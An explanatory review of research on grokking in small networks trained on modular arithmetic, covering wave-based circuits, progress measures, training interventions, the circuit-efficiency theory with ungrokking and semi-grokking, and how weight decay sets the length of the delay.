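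Real networks usually have ReLU neurons rather than squaring ones. He et al. trained a network with ReLU, then replaced the ReLU with other activation functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the square, the fourth power or the absolute value, but fell to about 4% with the cube. Their explanation is that ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|, and the x part cancels across neurons whose phases are evenly spread.

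At the start of training, a neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. For each frequency, let α and β be the sizes of its wave in the neuron's input and output weights, and let D be the difference between twice the input phase and the output phase. While the weights are small,

dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D

dD/dt ≈ −p(4β − α²/β) sin D

Each frequency's equations don't involve the others, so the frequencies grow independently. Growth is fastest when D is near zero, and doubling both α and β makes it four times as fast. A frequency that starts slightly larger or better aligned therefore pulls far ahead, until the neuron effectively has only one frequency. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates.

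The proofs cover a narrower case than the experiments. They apply to squaring neurons trained on the whole table from very small weights, with infinitely small steps, and only to the early part of training. In that case, if all frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest misalignment becomes the main one with high probability. But a network that trains on the whole table has no unseen examples, so it cannot grok. For ReLU, the group proves only that updates leak slightly from the main frequency into its multiples, and that the leak shrinks as the multiple grows. Squaring neurons also train badly in practice, because a few well-aligned ones grow so fast that they dominate the output.

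He et al. base their account of grokking itself on observation. They trained a network of 512 ReLU neurons with weight decay on 75% of the table for p = 23, and saw three stages.

1. **Memorisation**, up to about step 2,200. The network first learned the pairs that were in the training set in both orders. Its accuracy on training pairs that appeared in only one order dropped to zero before it learned those as well. By the end, each neuron had a main frequency, with noise at the others.
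2. **First generalisation stage**, up to about step 10,000. The training loss kept pushing the weight norm up, while weight decay removed the weaker frequencies from each neuron. Test loss fell sharply.
3. **Second generalisation stage.** With training loss almost flat, weight decay took over. The norm fell, and test accuracy crept towards 100%.

This does not closely match the run by Nanda and colleagues. In that run, the key frequencies played no part in memorisation, and the weights were already shrinking during circuit formation. In the p = 23 network, the memorising solution was already a noisy version of the general one, and the norm was still growing when test loss fell. The networks, primes and training fractions all differ, so it is unclear which pattern is more typical. The p = 23 network also had less test accuracy left to gain after memorisation. It adds a and b symmetrically,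 so memorising the answer for (a, b) also gave it the answer for (b, a), and it reached about 70% test accuracy during memorisation.

Restricted and excluded loss would be of little use here because the p = 23 network uses all 11 available frequencies, leaving no small set to keep or remove. He et al. instead measured how concentrated each neuron's weights were on one frequency.

### How useful are the measures?

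Nanda and colleagues chose which five of the 56 frequencies to keep by examining the finished p = 113 network, so somebody watching the network at epoch 5,000 would not know which to choose. In a footnote, they suggest computing excluded loss separately for all 56 frequencies and taking the highest value, and they report broadly similar curves. This works without the finished network, but it still requires knowing that the general solution is made of waves, which nobody would know for a task that had not been reverse-engineered.

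The measures also don't predict when the jump will happen, as the group admitted. A falling restricted loss is a sign that the network is changing, but no known level of it marks the point where test accuracy must rise. The measures can also give very little warning. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, adapted restricted loss to a task where the network decides whether two numbers are both odd or both even. Restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss did, though the plateau on this task can last for thousands of epochs.

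Keeping only the strongest frequencies is also a fairly lenient test, because a network's output can pass it while much of the network's internal activity remains unexplained. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) reports that several modified transformers kept over 99% of their test accuracy when only the top five frequencies remained in their logits. Yet in one variant, no single frequency explained more than about 29% of the variance in neuron activity.

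Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, object that existing measures describe properties of networks with small weights without proving that small weights require those properties. They argue that weight decay makes the embeddings more uniform, and propose a simpler measure, the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers:

MED = (1/p) Σ ‖φ(i + 1) − φ(i)‖

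where φ(i) is the embedding of i. It needs no key frequencies, and it followed test loss closely for four primes between 47 and 379.

I̶t is not clear that MED measures what they want it to.

The formula does not correct for the overall size of the embeddings, so MED also falls when weight decay shrinks all of them. Consecutive numbers also do not have to end up close together. At frequency 52, one of the key frequencies for p = 113, neighbours are about 166° apart on the circle. MED also gives no advance warning, because it moves at the same time as test loss.

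Gu and colleagues also claim that the layout of the training set limits how far test accuracy can rise. With p = 97, they kept a square block of the table out of training and trained on 30% of the remaining pairs. Test accuracy peaked at 99% with a small block and at 57% with the largest. As they describe the procedure, though, the largest block also cut the training set to about 18% of the whole table, so the training set's size changed along with its layout.

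In a later review of the forum post, Nanda is proud of the original work as proof that researchers can reverse-engineer a trained network, but writes that people often overrate it and take too much interest in its specific findings about modular addition and grokking. The techniques were specific to this task. Nanda calls grokking "a fragile and transitionary state" that needs just the right settings, and thinks it can mislead people about how language models learn.

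### Interfering with the change

If the circuit forms before test accuracy jumps, it may cause the jump, or something else, such as a slow fall in the weight norm, may cause both. Telling these possibilities apart requires intervening during training, and researchers tried several such interventions in 2026.

Lin and Wang briefly raised or lowered weight decay, restored it, and recorded when the network generalised. They repeated this at hundreds of points along the plateau, in 70 runs over three tasks. In their example run on odd and even numbers, the network fitted the training set by epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy at about epoch 9,600. Before about epoch 5,000, the brief changes shifted the rise in test accuracy earlier or later with no consistent pattern. After that, stronger decay made the rise come earlier and weaker decay delayed it, roughly in proportion to the size of the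 change.

Test accuracy was still at chance when this pattern appeared, and the weight norm stayed within about 4% of its value at the start of the plateau across the runs on this task. So the network had changed in some way that did not show up in test accuracy, weight norm or restricted loss, but the experiment does not identify what changed.

In *Where Grokking Happens*, Yang (2026) replaced the activity of a two-layer transformer's embeddings, attention layers and neuron layers with averages, in every combination, shortly before and after the jump in test accuracy. All three became more useful for unseen examples, by 0.99, 1.01 and 0.85 bits per example respectively, compared with networks that never generalised. This counts against the idea that the neuron layers memorise and attention then takes over. Removing a fixed set of frequencies from the first attention layer also did more damage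 after the jump than before it, by 2.8 bits on unseen examples and 1.1 on training examples. The main result held when Yang chose the frequencies before the network generalised, which partly answers the worry about choosing them with hindsight. Yang concludes that the network recodes a circuit it already has. If that is right, the "competing circuits" are not two separate sets of parts, at least in this transformer.

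Several groups have delayed grokking by disrupting training, but their interventions were less specific.

- *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) describes mixing the network's internal representations at every step, which delayed the jump by about 5,000 steps on average. With the weight norm held to its usual course, the delay was about 8,300 steps, so the norm does not account for the effect.
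- In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), interfering with the main directions of weight movement after memorisation delayed grokking, and at full strength none of 12 runs generalised. However, confining training to any 16 directions out of 290,000 also prevented it.
- *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) compares three kinds of task. Suppression delayed or prevented grokking in all of them, while a mild boost sped it up in two and had no effect on modular arithmetic.

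These results suggest that something in the disrupted process is necessary, but many kinds of damage would slow learning down.

In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Howe (2026) tried to supply the right structure instead of breaking it. Howe trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the table for p = 97 and added a second loss that pulled together the internal representations of certain training pairs. One condition grouped pairs with the same sum, which is the structure the task needs. Another grouped pairs with the same difference, which needs the same waves in a different combination. A third grouped pairs at random.

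| Training condition | Runs that generalised within 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10 of 10 |
| Same sum | 22 of 30 |
| Same difference | 14 of 15 |
| Random groups | 0 of 20 |
| Ordinary training with the weight norms of the same-sum runs | 0 of 15 |

In the last row, the extra loss doubled or tripled the weight norm. Large weights alone stopped ordinary training from generalising, so the structured runs must have succeeded for some reason other than their weight norm. Howe concludes that the delay is the time the network takes to form the right structure.

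The evidence for that is mixed. Random groups force the network to memorise even more, so it is unsurprising that they block generalisation. Runs grouped by the correct sum succeeded less often than ordinary runs, and the typical run was slower at two of the three grouping strengths. At the highest strength, the best run generalised after 2,000 epochs instead of 5,500, but the median saving was only about 20%. Howe got a much larger effect by holding down the weight norm, which made the median run generalise 8.6 times faster without giving the network any information about structure.

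## Why would weight decay favour the general solution?

One explanation is that a memorising solution may need much larger weights than the general solution to fit the training examples equally well and answer with equal confidence. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it would favour the general solution. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) developed this idea into a theory in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* and used it to predict two kinds of behaviour that they had never seen reported.

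### Efficiency and the balance of forces

Varma and colleagues treat the network as a memorising circuit and a general circuit whose logits add up. A circuit's efficiency is how large a logit it produces for a given weight norm. They write weight decay as a penalty on top of the cross-entropy:

loss = cross-entropy + (λ/2)P²

where P is the weight norm and λ is again the strength of the decay. Under plain gradient descent, this penalty has the same effect as shrinking the weights directly.

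After memorisation, larger weights still lower the cross-entropy but raise the weight penalty, so training settles where the two effects cancel. The cross-entropy is still above zero at that point, and a larger logit for the correct answer would reduce it by the same amount whichever circuit produced it. The general circuit is more efficient because it produces the same logit with a lower penalty. According to the theory, a network leaves the memorising solution because training can reduce the total loss by strengthening the general circuit and shrinking the memorising one, even though training accuracy is already perfect.

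How complete the exchange is depends on how fast logits grow with the weights. In a ReLU network with κ layers and no bias terms, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the logits by c^κ. Scaling a circuit's logits by s therefore scales its norm by s^(1/κ). Suppose both circuits give the same logits on the training examples, and that at strength 1 the general circuit has norm 1 and the memorising circuit has norm 2. With κ = 1.2, there are several ways to supply a total strength of 9:

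| General circuit | Memorising circuit | Total squared norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 155.8 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 61.3 |
| 9 | 0 | 38.9 |
| 8 | 1 | 36.0 |

The last row shows the split with the smallest weight-decay penalty. Varma and colleagues prove that when κ is below 2, each circuit's best strength is proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)), where P is its norm at strength 1. Here that gives a ratio of 8 to 1, so a little memorisation remains. When κ is 2 or more, the penalty is smallest when the more efficient circuit has all the strength. Neither result depends on λ, which changes the total strength but not how it is divided between the circuits.

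### Three ingredients

According to the theory, grokking needs three things:

1. **A general circuit.** The task has a solution that works on unseen examples as well as one that only memorises.
2. **Efficiency.** The general circuit reaches the same training loss with a smaller weight norm.
3. **Slow learning.** The general circuit takes longer to develop, so the memorising circuit dominates at first.

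To check that these are enough, Varma and colleagues simulated two fixed look-up tables and let training adjust only their strengths. The general table was right on all examples, while the memorising table was right on the training examples but confidently wrong on unseen ones. Each strength was the product of two numbers, so the gradient for one number was proportional to the other. The first number started at 0 for both tables. The second started at 1 for the memorising table and 0.005 for the general one, so the memorising table's first number initially grew 200 times as fast as the general table's.

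With all three ingredients, the general table started to grow noticeably at around step 2,500 and then replaced the memorising one, producing the usual grokking curves. When the group made the general table less efficient by raising its norm from 1 to 4, that table never grew and test loss stayed high. When both tables learned at the same speed, test loss fell together with training loss. The group did not simulate removing the first ingredient, but without a general table the simulation could not have produced right answers on unseen examples.

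The simulation shows that the ingredients are sufficient, but real networks may not have them in this form. Varma told the podcast AXRP (2024) that treating the circuits as independent is "completely unrealistic", because in practice they share many weights. The theory also requires no intermediate circuits between the two families. In the small network that He and colleagues trained on addition mod 23, the memorising solution was already a noisy version of the wave-based one, so the families may not always be clearly separate.

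Varma and colleagues also tracked the circuits through a real training run. They counted the part of the logits made of cos(w(a + b − c)) waves as the general circuit's output and the rest as the memorising circuit's. Training accuracy was perfect by step 200, when the weight norm peaked. By step 1,500 the general circuit gave the right answer a higher logit than the memorising circuit did, and test loss began to fall at step 3,500. That order fits the theory. However, the memorising circuit's logit also rose between steps 200 and 1,500 while the norm fell, so both circuits were becoming more efficient. The method also tends to count some of the memorising circuit's output as the general circuit's.

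### The critical dataset size

So far the theory has assumed that the general circuit is more efficient. Varma and colleagues argue that whether it is depends on the number of training examples.

If one network is trained on some examples and another on the same examples plus one more, the second should not be more efficient than the first, because otherwise it would also have been the better solution for the smaller set. If the first network already gets the extra example right, its weights don't need to change and efficiency stays the same. If it gets the example wrong, the weights have to change to fit it, which increases their norm. A general circuit gets every new example right, so its efficiency should not depend on the size of the training set, whereas a memorising circuit should become less efficient as the set grows because it fails on nearly every new example.

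With only a few examples, memorising is very easy and probably needs smaller weights than a general rule. If memorising needs larger weights with each added example and the general rule does not, there should be a number of examples, called the critical dataset size, at which the two are equally efficient. The theory predicts grokking well above this size and continued memorising well below it. A small table may not have enough cells to reach the critical size, which is one possible reason why Power and colleagues' network failed to generalise on x³ + xy² + y even when trained on 95% of the table.

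The strength of weight decay, λ, should not affect the critical size, because it multiplies the penalty for both circuits equally. It should still affect how long the change takes.

### Testing the predictions

Varma and colleagues tested the theory on one-layer transformers trained on addition mod 113.

Varma et al. (2023) tested how efficiency depends on dataset size by comparing the weight norms of memorising and general networks at equal logits. They produced memorising networks by training on random labels, which no rule can predict. For general networks, they trained on large datasets and kept the networks whose logits came almost entirely from the sine and cosine waves. As predicted, the memorising networks needed a larger norm when they had more examples to learn, and the general networks did not. Results varied a lot between random starting weights, and the most efficient memorising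 networks were more efficient than some general ones. The general networks were all trained on large datasets, so their constant efficiency at small sizes is an extrapolation.

The theory predicts that a network with the general solution will lose it if training continues on too few examples, an effect called ungrokking. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole table, then continued on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy dropped sharply from near-perfect to near zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. They saw the same effect on other arithmetic and permutation tables.

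These networks forgot the general solution when they were trained further on only some of their old examples, whereas neural networks often forget old tasks because they are trained on new ones. Varma argues on AXRP that this forgetting counts against two other explanations of grokking. If a network only had to find a good representation of the numbers, or to reach a general solution by chance, there would be no reason for it to lose the solution once it had it.

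According to the theory, the drop should happen at the same dataset size whatever the strength of weight decay. On modular addition, the curves for different strengths overlapped almost perfectly, as they did for most of the other tables. This is probably the most impressive of the four results, because one might easily have expected stronger decay to protect the general solution. The theory predicts that a critical size exists, but not its value.

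Near the critical dataset size, a network might end up with a mixture of the two circuits and show a late rise to only middling test accuracy, which is called **semi-grokking**. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from scratch, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least six clearly showed semi-grokking at the end of training, including one whose test accuracy settled at 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. One run with 1,532 examples reached about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for 10 million more. Its weight norm then dropped suddenly and its accuracy rose to 100%, perhaps because training had found a more efficient general circuit.

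Semi-grokking is weaker evidence for the theory than ungrokking because the theory allowed for it but did not require it. A mixture of circuits is optimal only when κ is below 2. If κ is the number of layers, as in the argument that introduced it, a network with two or more layers of weights should end up with one circuit. The mixtures suggest that real circuits do not grow by scaling all their weights together.

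### Is there one critical size?

In these experiments, the amount of data needed for a given test accuracy depends on where training starts. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 examples ended at around 70% test accuracy. Networks that started with the general solution fell to 70% only when Varma and colleagues cut their training set to between 800 and 1,000 examples. On small datasets, these networks also reached a lower training loss than those trained from scratch, which therefore had not found the best available solution. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

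Later researchers often use "critical size" for something easier to measure, the amount of data below which a network doesn't generalise in the time allowed. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) reports such a threshold on modular addition and on two sets of text reviews. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a study of very small networks, also measures a threshold and calls Varma and colleagues' critical size its "mechanistic counterpart". These findings fit the theory but don't favour it strongly, because other accounts of grokking also predict that networks need a minimum amount of data.

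Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, repeated the experiment on addition mod 113 with transformers of different widths. A network of width 64 needed about 3,000 examples for near-perfect test accuracy, and one of width 32 about 4,000. For every width, they also report semi-grokking over a range of roughly 1,000 examples. They averaged accuracy over 11 runs, so some of the intermediate accuracies could come from a mixture of successful and failed runs, but they also show semi-grokking in an individual run.

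They also trained a network of width 8 on 3,000 examples, more than it could memorise. In some runs it memorised part of the training set and then began to generalise before it had fitted the rest. Its weight norm rose as it generalised, whereas in grokking the norm tended to fall. This fits the efficiency theory. A network that cannot memorise everything has to learn the rule to reduce its training loss further, while one that has already memorised everything mainly reduces its norm by learning the rule.

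### Challenges from later work

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) make the most direct challenge in *When Data Falls Short*. They trained a transformer on addition and subtraction mod 113 until it grokked, then used it as a teacher for a second network learning the same operations mod 107. They trained the second network partly to match the teacher's output probabilities. Trained on 20% of the table without a teacher, the second network had not generalised after 30,000 steps. With the teacher it generalised quickly, even without weight decay and while its weight norm was rising. Singh and colleagues take this to refute the idea that grokking requires a more efficient circuit and a falling norm.

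The experiment shows that a falling norm is unnecessary when a teacher helps. It is less clear whether the second network was below the critical size in the original sense. It trained on 20 per cent of the table for p = 107, or about 2,290 examples, whereas some of Varma and colleagues' networks generalised fully with fewer than 2,050 after millions of epochs. Thirty thousand steps may have been too few. The teacher also gives the network information that the training examples do not contain, a case the efficiency theory does not cover.

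The theory's biggest acknowledged gap is that grokking can happen without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggest that ordinary gradient descent has a similar but weaker preference for efficient circuits, which would also explain why grokking usually takes longer when weight decay is weaker. On AXRP, Varma agreed that networks which grok without weight decay should then ungrok below some dataset size. The efficiency theory doesn't predict the result in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), where a network lost the general solution after around ten million steps without weight decay, although its training set had not changed.

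Recent measurements of the weight norm mostly agree with the theory but don't test it closely. Kataria tracked 14 runs with a substantial delay before generalising, and the norm was always lower when the network generalised than when it had memorised. Manir and Rupa found that five networks of the same width had similar norms when they grokked. Weight decay tends to reduce the norm whatever the circuits are doing, so both results would also fit an account in which generalisation becomes possible below a certain norm.

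That simpler account does not easily explain Howe's control runs, which copied the weight norms of successful runs. None of the control runs generalised, even with the norms of a run that had grokked twice as fast as usual. But those norms were unusually large, so the control runs do not show what would happen with small ones.

### Why waves are cheap

The efficiency theory doesn't explain why the general circuit uses waves. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical reason.

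The margin is the correct logit minus the highest wrong one, on the example where this gap is smallest. The normalised margin is the margin after rescaling the weights to norm 1. It is therefore a form of efficiency that counts the lead over the wrong answers instead of the correct logit alone. Colin Wei and colleagues proved that as weight decay's penalty on the norm becomes very weak, the normalised margin of the solution with the lowest total loss approaches the largest possible value.

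Morwani and colleagues studied addition modulo p in networks with one hidden layer of at least 4(p − 1) squaring neurons. They proved that in every such network with the largest possible normalised margin over the whole table of sums, each neuron uses a single frequency, and its output phase is the sum of its two input phases. Other researchers had already found these properties in trained networks. Weights without this pattern can also fit the whole table, but with a smaller margin.

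For the same norm, a neuron contributes more to the margin if it concentrates on one frequency. Let u, v and w be the sizes of its wave at a given frequency in its weights for a, for b and for the output. If the phases line up, the neuron's average contribution to the margin is proportional to uvw summed over frequencies, while its norm limits u² + v² + w², also summed over frequencies. Let that limit be 1. A neuron that uses only one frequency can have u = v = w = 1/√3, which makes the product about 0.19. If it divides its weights equally between two frequencies, each product is about 0.07 and the total is about 0.14.

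The proof uses an unusual norm, which sums the cubes of the neurons' individual norms instead of their squares. Morwani and colleagues also trained ReLU networks for p = 71 with a penalty on the ordinary norm, and a typical neuron had about 90% of its strength at one frequency. With squaring neurons and the norm from the proof, that share was almost exactly 100%.

The theorem also requires the network to use every available frequency. The networks without trainable embeddings that McCracken and colleagues studied do this, but the transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained used only three to five frequencies. For a fixed number of neurons, He and colleagues found that using all the frequencies with evenly spread phases gave the largest gap between the logits for right and wrong answers. If efficiency decides the outcome, it is puzzling that transformers use so few.

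A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes training on the whole table, where every solution that fits the data is general. It shows that using waves is the way to add that needs the smallest weights, but not that adding needs smaller weights than memorising part of the table. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the argument to partial tables. For two-layer networks of squaring neurons, they proved that if the training set has substantially more than p^(5/3) of the p² pairs, any network that fits it with close to the largest possible margin will get most unseen pairs right. The required share of the table shrinks as p grows, halving when p is eight times as large.

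This is close to, but not quite, a derivation of the critical dataset size. Mohamadi and colleagues measure the margin relative to the largest single weight, which they consider a better match for AdamW than the ordinary norm. Their result doesn't cover smaller training sets, so it does not prove that memorising needs smaller weights there. It also ignores constant and logarithmic factors, so it doesn't give a threshold for a particular p.

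### Why is the general circuit slow?

Efficiency explains why the general circuit eventually dominates, but not why the network learns it after the memorising one. Varma and colleagues built this slow learning into their simulation through their choice of starting values, and they list its cause among their open questions.

Their tentative explanation comes from a 2022 forum post by Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris. A network can memorise examples one at a time, and each one reduces the loss by itself. A general circuit has several parts that only work together, such as the input and output waves of a neuron. While both waves are small, neither has much gradient to make it grow, so growth is slow at first and then speeds up. Varma adds that the circuit must exist in a faint form in the random starting weights, since otherwise there would be no gradient towards it. The growth equations that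 He and colleagues derived fit this description, because each wave grows in proportion to the size of the other.

Still, this can't be the whole explanation, because the delay depends strongly on the amount of data. In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, adding training examples beyond the threshold cut the time to generalise from 3,500 steps to 500 but hardly changed the time to memorise. The general circuit presumably had as many parts as before, so something else must have made it form faster.

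Mohamadi and colleagues give another possible reason. Early in training, a network's internal features may hardly change. They prove that a network in that state cannot reduce its average squared error on modular addition much unless it trains on a fixed share of the table, however large p is. It can still fit the training examples, so memorisation comes first and generalisation comes only after the features change. They have not proved the same limit for the share of wrong answers.

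Researchers also only partly understand how the waves then develop. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) models them as appearing one at a time in a small network, but notes that a precise explanation of their emergence "remains open". In October 2026, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* was still investigating what determines whether a neuron develops a dominant frequency or shrinks away under weight decay.

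## What sets the length of the delay?

In networks trained with weight decay, the plateau lasts roughly as long as weight decay takes to shrink the weights. The natural unit of time is 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With the common settings η = 0.001 and λ = 1, one unit is 1,000 steps. Theory and experiment agree fairly well on this unit. The number of units a run will take is harder to predict, especially when training data are scarce.

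### An L and a U

The idea comes from Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*. They trained networks at a fixed weight norm, rescaling the weights after every step, and recorded the final training and test losses for many norms. Plotted against the norm, the training loss is L-shaped, high at small norms, where the network cannot fit the examples, and near zero at all larger ones. The test loss is U-shaped, with its lowest point at an intermediate norm. The band around that point is known as the Goldilocks zone.

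A network that starts with weights above this zone soon finds nearby weights that fit the training data. The training loss is flat there, so only weight decay moves the network slowly towards the zone. A network that starts inside or below the zone generalises about as soon as it fits the data. Liu and colleagues suggest that grokking is rare in ordinary practice because standard starting weights are not too large.

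They tested this by trying to produce grokking where it does not normally occur. In a toy problem, they trained one small network to imitate another from 100 examples. When its starting weights were twice the usual size, the imitating network failed to generalise without weight decay, generalised late with weak decay, and did so sooner with strong decay. With half the usual size, it generalised early in all three cases. They then cut MNIST, a collection of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, to 1,000 training images and enlarged the starting weights. Test accuracy rose long after training accuracy. The same changes delayed generalisation on film reviews and on the properties of molecules, but the effect was weaker. On the reviews, the network fitted its training set within about 100 steps and began to generalise around step 1,000.

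They also nearly removed grokking from modular addition by holding the norm of a one-layer transformer at 0.8 times its usual starting value. Training and test accuracy then rose almost together. In Howe's later experiments, a lower norm likewise made grokking several times faster.

It is less obvious why this transformer groks from ordinary starting weights. Its norm grows while it memorises, then falls below the starting value as it generalises. Liu and colleagues argue that the right norm depends on how the network represents the numbers. If the representation is random, the later layers have to learn on the order of p² separate cases, but if it is orderly they have to learn only about p. Weights of a suitable size for the random representation are too large for the orderly one. The U shape is an observation, which they describe as common rather than provably universal.

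### From norm to time

If the training loss is so flat that its gradient can be ignored, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ. The squared norm V is then multiplied by (1 − ηλ)² per step, and the number of steps it takes to fall from V₁ to V₂ is

t ≈ log(V₁/V₂) / (2ηλ)

where log is the natural logarithm. At η = 0.001 and λ = 1, a tenfold fall in V takes about 1,150 steps. At λ = 0.1 it takes about 11,500. The starting norm matters much less, because a hundredfold fall takes only twice as long as a tenfold one.

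Liu and colleagues derived an equivalent formula and found that the time to generalise was inversely proportional to the weight decay λ over roughly two orders of magnitude on addition mod 113. On MNIST the relation held for λ between about 0.1 and 1, but with weaker decay the network generalised sooner than the formula predicts.

The derivation leaves something out. Shrinking all the weights together also shrinks the logits, which raises the training loss, and the gradient then pushes back. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, worked out what happens when both forces act. They studied gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in the limit of very weak decay, and proved that training has two phases:

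1. The weights follow the path they would have taken without weight decay, until the training loss stops falling.
2. After a time of order 1/λ, they drift along the set of solutions with that same training loss, always in the direction that reduces the norm fastest without leaving the set.

In the second phase, the weights move at a speed of λ times the length of the part of the weight vector that points along the set. That part cannot be longer than the whole vector, so V cannot fall faster than it would under weight decay alone. The simple formula therefore gives the shortest possible time in this idealised setting. The actual time is longer if most of the pull of weight decay points off the set, where the training loss cancels it.

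The theorem concerns the norm and does not guarantee that test loss improves. It also requires the weights to stay bounded without weight decay. This rules out cross-entropy on data that a network can fit perfectly, because larger weights always lower that loss, so the theorem does not cover most of the modular addition experiments. Kaifeng Lyu and colleagues had earlier proved a related two-phase result for networks with very large starting weights.

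*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) independently reached nearly the same result and gives an example small enough to work through by hand. A model with two weights predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and trains on a single sum, 1 + 1 = 2. Any weights that add up to 2 fit it perfectly, but only (1, 1) adds other numbers correctly. From a start at (−1, 1), training quickly reaches about (0, 2), which fits the example but is wrong in general. Weight decay then moves the weights along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 to the point with the smallest norm, (1, 1). In Musat's runs, the training loss became very low within about ten steps, while the test loss took a few hundred.

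The example also shows why the norm is an imperfect guide to the length of the delay. The difference w₁ − w₂ does not affect the fit to the training example, so only weight decay changes it, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ per step. For test inputs drawn independently from a standard bell curve, the average squared error is half the square of this difference, so it starts at 2. Getting it down to 0.01 takes about 2.6/(ηλ) steps. But V falls only from 4 to about 2, because half of the original V belongs to the solution that the model needs to keep. For a fall of that size, the simple formula gives only 0.35/(ηλ) steps.

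In small networks trained on modular addition, Musat found that the weight updates matched the predicted direction most closely during grokking itself.

Two papers from 2026 connect the drift to test error. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that ridge regression, which fits a linear model by minimizing squared error with weight decay, can fit its training data early, do badly on new data for a long time, and eventually do well. With enough examples and many more adjustable weights than examples, a small enough λ makes the delay arbitrarily long. In their simplest case, where the target is always zero, fitting the training data removes the random starting weights only in the directions that affect the training examples, and weight decay has to remove the rest.

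Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, cover a much broader class of networks but prove less about each one. They bound how much the network's output varies among inputs close to the same training example. Apart from three error terms that need not vanish, the bound is multiplied by 1 − 2ηλ at each step. A network that stays near zero training loss for long enough can therefore generalise late. Their proof assumes inputs from a continuous distribution, so it does not apply directly to a table of symbols.

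### Testing the formula

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* contains the most useful data for checking the formula. It reports ten runs at each of eight strengths of weight decay, using a one-layer transformer, half of the table for p = 97, and η = 0.001. All ten runs grokked at each of the four middle strengths. The third column below is the gap between 99% training accuracy and 99% test accuracy, calculated from the paper's averages, and the last column is log(V₁/V₂)/(2ηλ), calculated from the paper's measured norms.

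| λ | Steps to 99% test accuracy | Measured delay | Predicted delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12,700 | 12,100 | 9,700 |
| 0.3 | 4,900 | 4,200 | 3,950 |
| 0.5 | 3,150 | 2,150 | 2,400 |
| 1 | 2,100 | 990 | 1,140 |

These are good predictions for a formula with no adjustable constants. The paper's own version uses ηλ instead of 2ηλ, so it predicts delays twice as long, about 19,400 steps at λ = 0.1 and 2,280 at λ = 1. But the paper defines V as the squared norm, which weight decay alone shrinks at a rate of 2ηλ. The missing factor of 2 doesn't make the proved law wrong, since the law holds only up to a constant factor, but it changes how to interpret one finding. The paper measured V shrinking by 0.0014 per step and concluded that AdamW speeds up the contraction by about 40% compared with ηλ = 0.001. Compared with 2ηλ = 0.002, the contraction is about 30% slower, as one would expect if the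 training loss counteracts weight decay.

The formula does not fit the measurements perfectly. The paper multiplies each delay by λ and divides it by the logarithm of the norm ratio. By the formula above, the result should always be 1/(2η), or 500. The measured values fall steadily from 625 at λ = 0.1 to 434 at λ = 1, so the delay depends on λ more strongly than the formula allows. As λ falls from 1 to 0.1, the delay grows about twelvefold, while the formula predicts a factor of 8.5. The discrepancy is harder to see in the total number of steps, which grows only sixfold because it includes memorising, which took about half of the 2,100 steps at λ = 1.

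At λ = 0.5 and λ = 1, the measured delay is also shorter than the theoretical minimum. One likely reason is that the paper measured V₂ after the network had grokked, when the norm may already have fallen further. In addition, the theorem covers plain gradient descent, not AdamW.

None of the runs grokked at λ = 0.01 or 0.001, and the paper concludes that the decay was too weak to create a gap between the norms. A simpler explanation is that the runs were too short. They ended after 15,000 steps. The formula predicts that the norm at λ = 0.01 takes about 97,000 steps to fall by the same proportion as at λ = 0.1. In 15,000 steps, it predicts a 26% fall in V, and the measured fall was 19%.

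The formula does fail under strong decay. At λ = 2, V was practically the same before and after, which should mean no delay, yet three of ten runs grokked after about 44,000 steps on average. At λ = 5, none did. The derivation assumes that the training loss gets close to zero, and decay this strong probably keeps the weights too small for that.

The formula also poorly predicts the effect of the learning rate. Lowering η from 0.002 to 0.0001 should make grokking about 20 times slower, but the average grokking time rose from 840 steps to 100,350, a factor of about 120. The paper reports that a straight line in 1/η explains 92% of the variance, but that line gives negative grokking times at the two largest learning rates.

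The norm account also does not easily explain the difference in delay between two tasks. At p = 97, the delay was 950 steps for addition and 3,320 for multiplication. The paper attributes this to multiplication's larger norm ratio, but the logarithm of that ratio was only about 1.2 times as large as for addition. It also suggests that the multiplication table's richer structure makes it harder to memorise, but apart from the row and column for zero, it is only a relabelled addition table.

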